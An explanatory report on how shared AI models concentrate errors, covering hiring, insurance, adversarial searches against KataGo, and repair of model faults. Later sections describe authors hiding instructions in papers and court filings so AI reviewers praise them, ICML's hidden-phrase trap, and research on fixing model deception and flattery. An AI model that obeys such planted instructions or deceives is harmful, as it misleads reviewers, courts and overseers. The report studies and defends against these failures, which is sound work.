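Suppose 20 employers with similar jobs each interview the top quarter of applicants. If they rank applicants independently, the chance that n employers all reject a given applicant is 0.75ⁿ. This is 24% for five employers, 5.6% for ten and 0.3% for 20. If they all use the same model with the same criteria, they all reject the same people, so the chance stays at 75% however many employers the applicant tries.

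With 1,000 applicants, the 20 employers hold 5,000 interviews whether their rankings are independent or shared. Independent rankings leave only about three people without an interview, while a shared ranking gives 250 people 20 interviews each and the other 750 none. Researchers call it systemic exclusion when every employer turns down the same person.

Kim and colleagues used the CV ratings from their study of correlated errors to see where real language models fall between these extremes. In their simulation, every firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, roughly the same share as if five or six firms had judged them independently. The share was somewhat higher when all the models came from one company or were each company's latest, and much higher when every firm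 used the same model.

That 20% is not an error rate. The independent baseline assumes that employers choose at random. If 20 employers instead shared the same perfect ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview. Every employer should also reject applicants who lack a nursing licence when the job requires one.

The harm falls on suitable applicants. If five employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants and their errors are independent, all five will reject one suitable applicant in 100,000. If they share a model and so make the same errors, all five will reject one in ten.

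### How a better model can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can make employers worse off even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. For example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, one outstanding and two ordinary, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's recruiter judges independently, ranking the outstanding applicant first 70% of the time and last otherwise. The algorithm ranks her first 85% of the time and last otherwise, but gives both firms the same ranking. The chance that one of the firms hires her is 91% with the recruiters but only 85% with the algorithm, because both firms pass her over whenever the algorithm ranks her last.

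| What the firms use | Firm A hires her | Firm B hires her | Neither hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 45.5% | 45.5% | 9% |
| Firm A uses the algorithm, firm B a recruiter | 55% | 40% | 4.5% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |

Firm A gains by switching to the algorithm. Firm B then gains by switching too, because 42.5% is more than 40%. Both firms end up worse off than when they used recruiters, although each made a sensible choice.

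The result depends on how much better the algorithm is. If it ranked the outstanding applicant first 95% of the time, the two firms together would miss her only 5% of the time, and both would gain from using it. The result also requires the algorithm's mistakes to be severe. If it ranked her second whenever it didn't rank her first, the second firm to choose would hire her in those cases.

Kim and colleagues found both effects when they simulated markets with 15 firms and 30 applicants whose suitability they had rated by hand. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms did worst when they all shared one model, because they were less likely to hire the highest-rated applicants. Firms did best when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models ranked applicants more similarly than randomly chosen models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

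### Do applicants lose on average?

Creel and Hellman's objection in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) is moral and applies whether or not employers are worse off. They argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a serious moral wrong in itself. An employer that rejects people for using an unusual font treats them arbitrarily, but they can apply elsewhere. If many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built from the same data, a person can be excluded from a wide range of opportunities for an equally arbitrary reason.

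Peng and Garg reply in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024) that applicants may gain on average. Employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill, so when someone turns down an offer, the employer goes to the next person on its list. About as many people therefore find work under a shared ranking as under separate ones, but under a shared ranking the highest-ranked people get offers from every employer and can choose the job they like best.

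Kim, Peng, Garg and colleagues tested this with 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each, so half of the applicants stayed unemployed however firms ranked them. The applicants who were hired came closest to their first choice when every firm used the same model, and ended up furthest from it when firms ranked people at random. A rough calculation for a market of this size suggests that the average hired applicant gets about her third choice of 30 with one shared ranking, and about her 13th or 14th with independent random rankings.

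A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying to many firms. When firms ranked people at random, someone who applied to all 30 was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when the firms shared a model. The smaller advantage helps people who don't have time for dozens of applications.

These gains don't answer Creel and Hellman's concern, because the measure of job quality leaves out people who didn't get a job. Suppose the same 60 people compete for 30 new jobs in each of five years. If the firms' rankings are random and change every year, about 3% of people get no job in any of the five years. If the firms keep using one unchanged model, the same half get no job every year. The average can therefore improve while the model's errors repeatedly affect the same people.

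### Can separate training give people another chance?

Employers could try to restore variety by each training their own model, but they may all have to use the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies mathematically when several models trained on one dataset are much less likely to all be wrong about a person than a single model is to be wrong about them.

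The effect of sharing a model depends on where its errors come from. Some errors result from random choices during training, such as the model's starting values, so training again with different choices gives a person another chance at a correct decision. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for "replicable" learning methods, which almost always produce the same model from different samples of data if the random choices are the same. The errors of such a method depend mainly on the random choices. If employers use different ones, the chance that all their models are wrong about a person falls exponentially with the number of models.

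Other errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 is well qualified but has a very unusual career, and all the employers train their models on the same 10,000 records. There is a 37% chance that the records include nobody like her, in which case every model may reject her. Reducing that chance to 1 in 1,000 takes about 69,000 records. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for extra data.

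Their work is purely theoretical and doesn't show which kind of error is more common in hiring. The example also assumes that the records are correct. If past recruiters wrongly rejected people with unusual careers, every model would learn the same mistake more thoroughly from a larger set of records.

### The lawsuit against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a California federal court, concerns one supplier whose software screens job applicants for many employers. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. He alleges that companies using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, several of them within hours (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its technology considers only qualifications.

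In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that Workday could be acting as the employers' "agent", according to Financial Express's *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'*. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 did. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring class claims that could cover millions of people. Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the group of applicants in the age claim. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

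The two sides disagree partly about whether there was a shared fault. Workday says that two different companies built the three tools and trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a tool and from nearly 500 that had not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). If Workday is right, many of these employers shared a supplier but not a model. But the comparison relies on statements from people in the lawsuit, who are not a random sample of applicants.

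A long run of rejections doesn't show that one model caused them. If each application has a 3% chance of success and employers decide independently, someone who applies for 100 jobs has about a 5% chance of being rejected for all of them. Among thousands of such applicants, hundreds would be rejected every time.

Investigators could learn more by comparing the scores different employers give the same person, but applicants don't see these scores. Many applicants may not know that employers use AI, which experts think could explain why there have been few such lawsuits, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

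### Why insurers can't pool shared losses

Suppose an insurer sells policies that each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $10,000 per policy, but the insurer also needs capital to survive a bad year. The second column of the table shows how much capital per policy, beyond the expected loss, would cover independent losses in all but one year in 1,000.

The third column assumes that the policyholders share an AI model. Each still has a 0.9% chance of a loss from unrelated causes. Each year, there is also a 1 in 200 chance that a fault in the model causes a loss for a fifth of the policyholders. The expected loss is still $10,000 per policy.

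| Policies sold | Capital per policy, independent losses | Capital per policy, possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| 1,000 | $11,000 | $210,000 |
| 10,000 | $3,200 | $202,000 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $200,000 |

Each additional policy makes the average loss more predictable when losses are independent. But if policyholders share a fault, a fifth of them claim together however many there are, so the capital needed per policy stops falling at about $200,000. This floor comes from the part of the variance formula that does not shrink as the number of policies grows.

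Capital costs money because investors expect a return on it. At 8% a year, holding $200,000 costs $16,000, so the insurer would have to charge about $26,000 per policy before expenses. With 10,000 independent policies it could charge about $10,300.

Insurers have a similar problem with hurricanes, which they reduce by also insuring houses in other regions. This may not work for AI. Brookings' *How insurance can mitigate AI risks* warns that AI losses could spread around the world quickly. Si (2026), in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry*, adds that covering different industries doesn't help an insurer if those industries all use functionally identical systems.

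A reinsurer, which insures other insurers, could still combine AI losses with unrelated ones such as earthquakes. This works only if the largest AI loss is small compared with the reinsurer's total capital. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. They expect almost no private cover above about $50 billion.

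Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen makes a similar distinction in his study *Understanding AI risk*. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he considers operational errors with clear causes and limited losses insurable under carefully designed policies. Failures that affect many organisations at once and losses for which responsibility is unclear are, he says, much harder to insure.

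Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, which compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They consider dependence on a few large models the clearest new problem for insurers, because one failure could produce claims from many customers at once. They relied on insurers' public statements, so their comparison doesn't show which claims insurers would pay.

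### What insurers have done

Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by other people. National Law Review describes three forms. The first excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third excludes injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

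The exclusions are optional, and insurers disagree about whether to use them. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called excluding AI a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Many wrong automated decisions cause none of the harms these forms list. A company accused of unfairly rejecting applicants would instead claim on its employment practices insurance, and many such policies don't clearly address automated decisions. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under policies that neither expressly cover nor exclude it.

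Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI, but in small amounts. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says no one offers the billions of dollars of cover that the largest AI companies want.

A limit on each policy doesn't prevent many policies from paying out together. If 1,000 customers each claimed $50 million after the same fault, the insurer would owe $50 billion. Some insurers therefore exclude losses caused by large-scale failures at the company that provides the model. This protects the insurer but leaves its customers exposed to a fault they can't control. The exclusion may also lead to disputes, because without detailed logs it can be impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's own settings caused a loss.

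Trout and colleagues identify six ways in which AI losses could accumulate across many policies:

| Source of losses | How they could coincide |
|---|---|
| Model providers | Three companies have over 80% of the business market, so one flaw could reach thousands of products |
| Cloud companies | Three companies supply about 60% of cloud computing, so an outage at one could stop many AI agents |
| Widely used applications | A bug or bad setting could affect every customer |
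| Weaknesses common to most models | One method of attack could work on nearly all of them |
| Changes in the law | One court ruling could make many companies liable |
| Interactions between AI agents | Agents could react to each other and amplify an error |

Most application developers keep a backup model provider, according to Trout and colleagues. This helps when the first provider's model stops working, but much less with wrong decisions if the backup model makes many of the same errors. A change in the law could cause a different problem by turning years of past decisions into claims at the same time.

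These are possible causes of loss, with no estimate of how likely or how large the losses would be. Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to develop them into scenarios with estimated losses, as modellers have done for cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that neither attacks on shared weaknesses nor interactions between agents have yet caused a major loss.

### Are the warnings overblown?

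Four authors, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would benefit if more companies worried about these losses. Others work for insurers, brokers, AI companies and universities. The listed authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

Some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the company and a co-author, replied that businesses can't adopt AI unless they know someone has quantified and managed the risk. In a survey by the Geneva Association, which represents insurance companies, more than 90% of businesses said they needed cover for AI risks. The survey shows demand for cover, but it doesn't measure how likely large shared losses are.

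Some of the company's own figures support the sceptics. Between 2023 and 2025, its index of reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while its index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Reported incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, although Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

However, a falling average is weak evidence about shared losses. In the insurance example, there is a 95% chance that ten years will pass without the shared fault. In that time, losses would average about $9,000 per policy, slightly less than the long-run average of $10,000. An insurer with 10,000 policies that relied on this record would hold about $3,000 of capital per policy when it needed about $200,000.

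## What happens when someone searches for a rare error?

Operators usually measure an error rate on ordinary cases, where people don't choose their inputs to cause an error. But someone who would gain from a wrong decision, such as an undeserved payment, may try different inputs until one produces it, then reuse that input or share it. The measured rate is then a poor guide to how many errors will follow.

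Suppose a system wrongly approves one in a million of the applications that someone might try. If an error has frequency p, the chance of finding it in k independent tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system makes a certain error in about one in a million ordinary cases, someone who searches for that error has a 63% chance of finding it in a million tries. If people then reuse the input that causes it in 2% of a million cases, the system makes 20,000 errors instead of about one. The discovery has the same effect as a shared fault that affects 2% of cases, although the system has not changed.

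Suppose the harm limit allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of more than 5,000 errors. A successful search would break it, so the required error rate depends on how many tries people make:

| Number of tries | Chance of finding a one-in-a-million error | Required error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in a billion |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 1 in 10 billion |

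Searchers who learn from each result need far fewer tries. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) significantly raised AI reviewers' scores for about 38% of rejected papers without changing the science. Each paper took about five minutes and cost about $1, and the gains often carried over to other AI models.

The figure of 20,000 assumes that the model gets the input wrong every time. If the model gets it wrong in only one run out of a million, copying that input gains almost nothing.

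### What makes a search worthwhile?

A search is worthwhile if all later uses of the error bring in more than finding it costs. If each try costs one cent, finding a one-in-a-million error costs $10,000 on average. At a gain of $500 per use, the search pays for itself after 20 uses, and 20,000 uses bring in $10 million. If each try instead takes an hour of form-filling at $20 an hour, the search costs $20 million on average and isn't worth making for 20,000 uses.

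The operator can't always control how hard it is to search for an error. If an agency uses a commercial model, a searcher may be able to practise on the same model privately, and the agency won't see the failed attempts.

The harm also depends on how fast the trick spreads and how soon someone closes the weakness. Suppose people use a trick ten times in the first week and the weekly number of uses doubles every week. The total will reach 2,550 uses after eight weeks and about 20,000 after 11, so closing the weakness after eight weeks instead of 11 prevents most of the harm. By the earlier audit formula, auditors who check one case in 1,000 and recognise half of the errors they see will first catch the trick after an average of 2,000 uses. They will take longer if searchers choose inputs that look ordinary.

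A trick is harder to reuse against a human workforce than against a single automated system. Suppose a trick fools 5% of clerks, cases go to clerks at random, and a clerk who sees through it reports it one time in ten. On average, the trick succeeds about once for every two reports. With a single automated system, a trick that works once may work every time, so there would be no failed attempts to report. The difference is one of degree, because clerks can share weaknesses too, and a good forgery may fool most of them.

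### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues searched for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program on games against fixed copies of KataGo. The attacking program could use KataGo's neural network to predict replies but could not see the network's internal settings.

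The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running at a setting much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. An operator who relied on that estimate would have had almost no warning.

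Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. Their search for it used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training, equivalent to running one graphics processor for six years.

Copying the strategy was much easier than finding it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The attacking program won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but human players adapted the idea and beat both. Switching to a different program may therefore give little protection against people who understand why a trick works.

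### Did the defences hold?

Wang and colleagues had earlier found a simpler trick that made KataGo end the game too soon when it played without looking ahead. They added a rule that prevented this, and the attacker that used the trick lost all 1,000 games against the corrected program. They then searched for a new attack and found the ring strategy.

KataGo's developers responded by including examples of the ring strategy in its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that this stopped the original attacker from winning at all, but further training raised the attacker's win rate to as much as 92%. They also tested two other defences. The table shows how newly trained attackers did when the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move:

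| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. A defender might therefore keep up if it learns of each attack quickly and can fix every copy. However, the final attacker still needed only 26% of the computing used to train the program it beat.

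Tseng and colleagues expected Go to favour the defender, because the rules restrict what an attacker can do and the programs are far better than people. Casework differs in ways that could help either the attacker or the defender. A form with a few boxes gives an applicant less room to experiment than a Go board does, but a form that accepts long documents may give much more. An applicant also can't usually practise thousands of times against the agency's own system.

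### Hidden instructions in peer review

Journals and conferences ask researchers to review a paper before publishing it, and some reviewers now give the paper to a language model. An author can try to influence the review by hiding instructions in the paper that the model can read but a person is unlikely to notice.

In July 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 papers posted online with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise the paper or recommend accepting it. The 18 papers used only six wordings, and seven shared one of them exactly, which suggests that authors copied from each other. The true number of papers submitted with such instructions is probably higher, because authors can remove the instructions before posting their papers publicly.

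How well the trick works is less clear. Lin cites research in which planted instructions raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, however, they had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for critical comments. Some people defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers, but Lin replies that a neutral trap would not ask for a favourable review.

The practice has continued. In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper whose authors admitted hiding an instruction in a revised version, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*. Readers noticed the instruction only after publication. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes another case, which the researcher Nick Brown found by searching for a word that such instructions often contain. Such a search takes little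 effort, but it can miss instructions that use new wording.

The same trick has appeared in court cases. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in court filings, then hid more after someone discovered the first ones.

### Can small tests forecast rare failures?

A test of 1,000 inputs will probably miss a failure that affects one input in 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict such failures before they appear. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models.

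Their method relies on an input's elicitation probability, the chance that a single run on that input produces the unwanted behaviour. An input that seems safe in one run may still produce that behaviour once in 10,000 runs. They estimate this probability for every test input, then extrapolate the trend in the ten highest values to a larger number of inputs.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 inputs fails once in a million runs (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of inputs, to about 2.7 for 10,000 inputs and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 inputs would then fail about once in 60 runs, often enough for someone to exploit it by trying repeatedly.

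Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous information. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. Forecasts missed by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been very far off. They were too low 34% of the time, and these underestimates matter most for safety because they make a system look less risky than it is.

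The experiments covered up to a thousandfold increase in requests, and assumed that later requests would be of the same kind as the test requests and that attackers would not adapt to the model's answers. The Go attacker adapted throughout its training, so this method would poorly predict what such an attacker could find. An operator can use it to estimate which failures ordinary users will come across by chance, but should expect a determined searcher to find worse ones.

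### Making the search less rewarding

An operator could limit how many times each person can try. With ten tries, one person has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a one-in-a-million error. But if 100,000 people each try ten times, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will find it, and that person can share it with the rest. A limit also doesn't stop people from searching privately on a copy of the model. Giving applicants less feedback would slow a search too, but honest applicants need to know why they were refused so they can appeal.

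Another option is to send each case to one of several models at random. If a trick works on only one model in five, four attempts in five will fail on average, and the failures may draw attention, as they would with human clerks. This helps less if the models share the weakness.

Random checks can deter people if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a trick gains a user $500, and auditors examine one case in 100 and recognise half of the tricks they see. The user has a 0.5% chance of losing the gain and paying a fine, so the fine has to be almost $100,000 to make the trick unprofitable on average. If auditors examine one case in ten, a fine of about $9,500 is enough.

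In 2026 ICML, a large machine-learning conference, hid a check in every paper to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to, and set penalties for doing so. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers hid instructions in the papers telling a language model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. Most models they tested followed the instructions more than 80% of the time.

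The organisers flagged 795 reviews (about 1% of the total) by 506 people and rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers. They acknowledged that anyone who knew about the check could easily get round it, so the count probably includes only the most careless cases.

Such checks can harm innocent people. ICML's organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review, and a person inspected every flagged review. Michigan's unemployment agency had no such protection when its software automatically accused claimants of fraud. Even a precise check can cause confusion. NeurIPS, another AI conference, also hid instructions in papers, and The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that one reviewer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had added them. He also objected that treating reviewers as suspects damages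 trust.

Some tasks give nobody a reason to search for errors. If a system transcribes old weather records, no one profits from a misread temperature, so the error rate on ordinary records remains a reasonable guide. Benefits decisions are mixed, because applicants have a reason to look for wrong approvals but not for wrong refusals. An agency could use the ordinary error rate for refusals and the search model for approvals. It would still need to monitor both kinds of error, because if it adopts a stricter rule to stop a trick, it may also refuse more honest applicants.

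## How much does it help that every copy can be fixed at once?

Anyone who finds a trick that works on one copy of an automated system can use it on every copy, but the operator can also fix the weakness in every copy. An agency with 1,000 clerks has to retrain each one, and if the training corrects a mistake in nine out of ten, 100 clerks keep making it. An operator who corrects a rule in shared software corrects it for every later case.

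In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) supports this view by comparing two of his own studies. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with fictitious CVs. Applicants with names typical of white Americans got 50% more invitations to interview. The study took months of covert work, and its average across employers didn't show which firms had discriminated.

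The second study examined a program that chose patients for extra care and had affected about 100 million people in the United States. The program used healthcare spending to measure how sick patients were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Removing the bias would more than double the number of Black patients who got extra help. The researchers found the bias by comparing the program's outputs for large numbers of patients, then built a prototype without it.

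Mullainathan therefore claims that bias in an algorithm is easier to discover and easier to correct. Discovering it depends on access to data. In an earlier paper with Cass Sunstein, Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan argued that algorithms can make discrimination far easier to detect, given the right safeguards. Mullainathan's safeguards include storing the data that developers use to build and test an algorithm, and a well-funded regulator with trained auditors. He noted that the United States had no such regulation.

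The second claim depends on people agreeing about what a correct result would be. Manish Raghavan, who led a study of 19 companies that sold hiring software, told Fortune (2019) that recommending more people doesn't guarantee recommending the right ones. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) describes a deeper disagreement between people who want to correct biased AI and people who want to keep AI out of some high-stakes decisions.

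Somebody also has to authorise the correction. The Robodebt calculation would have been easy to change, but Australian officials kept using it for more than four years.

### Which errors does repair remove?

A simple model shows how quickly repairs can reduce the error rate. The system's errors fall into classes, and class i makes a fraction f_i of all cases wrong. Whenever one of these errors occurs, someone recognises it with probability r, and engineers immediately remove the whole class. The chance that a class survives n cases is about exp(−n·r·f_i), which gives the expected error rate after n cases:

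Σ f_i · exp(−n·r·f_i)

The sum runs over all the classes. If the error rate starts at 0.1% and all classes are equally common, a million cases reduce it as follows:

| Number of classes | Errors per million cases from each class | Error rate left if people recognise every error | Error rate left if they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | Almost 0 | 0.037% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.037% | 0.09% |
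| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.09% | 0.099% |

With 100 classes of error, nearly all have appeared by the end, and engineers have removed them. With 10,000 classes, most have not appeared, and the error rate has barely changed.

The probability r includes the chance that anyone looks at the case. If auditors examine one case in 1,000 and nobody else reports errors, r is at most 0.001, and even the system with 100 classes has an error rate of 0.099% after a million cases.

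As in the earlier audit calculation, an error class causes the same number of errors on average before someone recognises it, however common it is. That number is 1/r, or 1,000 errors at r = 0.001. A class that spoils 1% of cases reaches it within 100,000 cases, while one that spoils one case in a million takes a billion. Repair therefore removes the most common classes first, which are the ones that could break a harm limit by themselves. The many rare classes that remain together produce errors at a fairly steady rate, so they are much less likely to cause a very bad year.

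In the model, a fault can't be removed until it begins to cause errors, so the clustered system's operator gets no practice on the fault that matters until the bad year. About 270 cases a day are then wrong, and the operator has 18 days to find and stop the fault before the total passes 5,000. An operator who could always do this would meet the earlier harm limit without making faults any rarer.

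### Faults too rare to be worth fixing

Software engineers use similar formulas, called reliability growth models, to predict how failures will decline as testers find and remove faults. One of the earliest, which Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972, assumes that all faults are equally common. The expected failure rate then falls by the same factor in each equal period of testing.

Real faults vary in frequency, which can make such a forecast far too optimistic. For example, half of a 0.1% error rate might come from 50 common classes and the other half from 5,000 rare ones, each a hundredth as common. If people recognise every error, the first 100,000 cases bring the rate down to 0.068%. Someone who expected the same proportional fall in each later batch of 100,000 would predict 0.002% after a million cases. The expected rate is actually 0.045%, about 22 times as high, because repairs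 have removed the common classes but few of the rare ones.

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published data on faults in nine of the company's software products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Most of the benefit of preventive repair came from fixing a few common faults, which users met early in a product's life. Adams also took into account that a fix can introduce a new fault. He concluded that for most faults found in mature software, a typical user should wait for a problem to occur before installing the fix.

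The same reasoning applies to an automated decision system that handles a million cases a year. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of causing errors in a tenth of cases for a week. An update would then introduce about 19 errors on average. A fix that prevents ten errors a year would offset them in about two years, but one that prevents a single error every ten years would take about 190.

Wide use of one system spreads its faults, but it also brings together the evidence needed to find them and makes more fixes worthwhile. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one computer appears about twice a year across 10,000 computers. A company whose model decides 100 million cases for many customers could remove nearly all of the 10,000 classes in the table if someone recognised every error and reported it to the company.

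### Side effects of retraining

Engineers can often correct an ordinary program by changing a few lines. In a language model, the same numerical settings affect many tasks, so training that corrects one fault can change the model's behaviour on other tasks.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied whether AI agents could make such corrections themselves. The research, which came partly from Anthropic, covered ten faults, including flattery, deception and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model. They tried each method for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and scored it on three to five tests of the fault. A separate check rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics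 or following instructions.

For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. These methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Corrections did not carry over well when the agents trained against only one test. So an operator who retrains a model on a few similar complaints might correct those examples without removing the underlying type of error.

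The methods reduced the faults but didn't remove them. When Chen and colleagues compared versions of their system on flattery, the complete version closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The repair model assumes engineers close the whole gap. If one repair to each of the 100 classes in the table removed only a quarter of that class's errors, the error rate would fall from 0.1% to 0.075% instead of almost to zero.

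Chen and colleagues also warn that correcting one fault can worsen another. They cite a finding that consistency training can reinforce a model's existing bad tendencies. Other researchers had used this method against flattery and against prompts designed to get around a model's rules.

In a further experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults at once in an early version of Opus 4.8, discarding attempts that made any fault significantly worse. They tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65% on an automated test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

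Checks for side effects detect only what they measure. The methods may have damaged abilities that the researchers didn't test. Similarly, OpenAI's evaluations didn't measure over-agreeableness, so they missed it in a GPT-4o update. The study also didn't examine whether the corrections survive extensive further training.

The agents need a test that measures a fault, so they cannot work on faults that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a gap in their approach. The repair model has the same gap, because a fault class with a very low f or r stays in the system.

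### Did Waymo's fleet-wide repairs work?

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, operates driverless taxis in several American cities. It owns the cars, so it can update the whole fleet without asking customers to do anything. Between December 2025 and July 2026 it reported three recalls of its driving software to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator:

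| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars recalled | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| First event in Waymo's account | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| First restriction on driving | None reported | 20 April | After a review on 20 April, then again on 19 May |
| Software repair finished | 17 November 2025 | Still in development in May 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
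| Later events | Most incidents that NHTSA identified came after the repair | Cars entered flooded streets in May | Cars entered roadworks again in November 2026 |

A software update caused the first problem. Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the update, deployed widely in mid-September, changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars stopped for a bus, but the software then wrongly treated them as obstructions and moved them on while the bus was still showing its signals. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

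Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed the repair between 5 and 17 November. Installation took 12 days of the eight weeks between the first known event and the finished repair, and most of the delay came before the repair was ready to install.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses. The Austin school district had reported 19 incidents by 24 November, when NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had fixed the software (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A district official said that another incident on 1 December showed that the changes had not solved the problem (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). The district's count had reached 23 by late January (Education Week, 2026). Incidents had apparently become less frequent, though schools were closed for part of that time.

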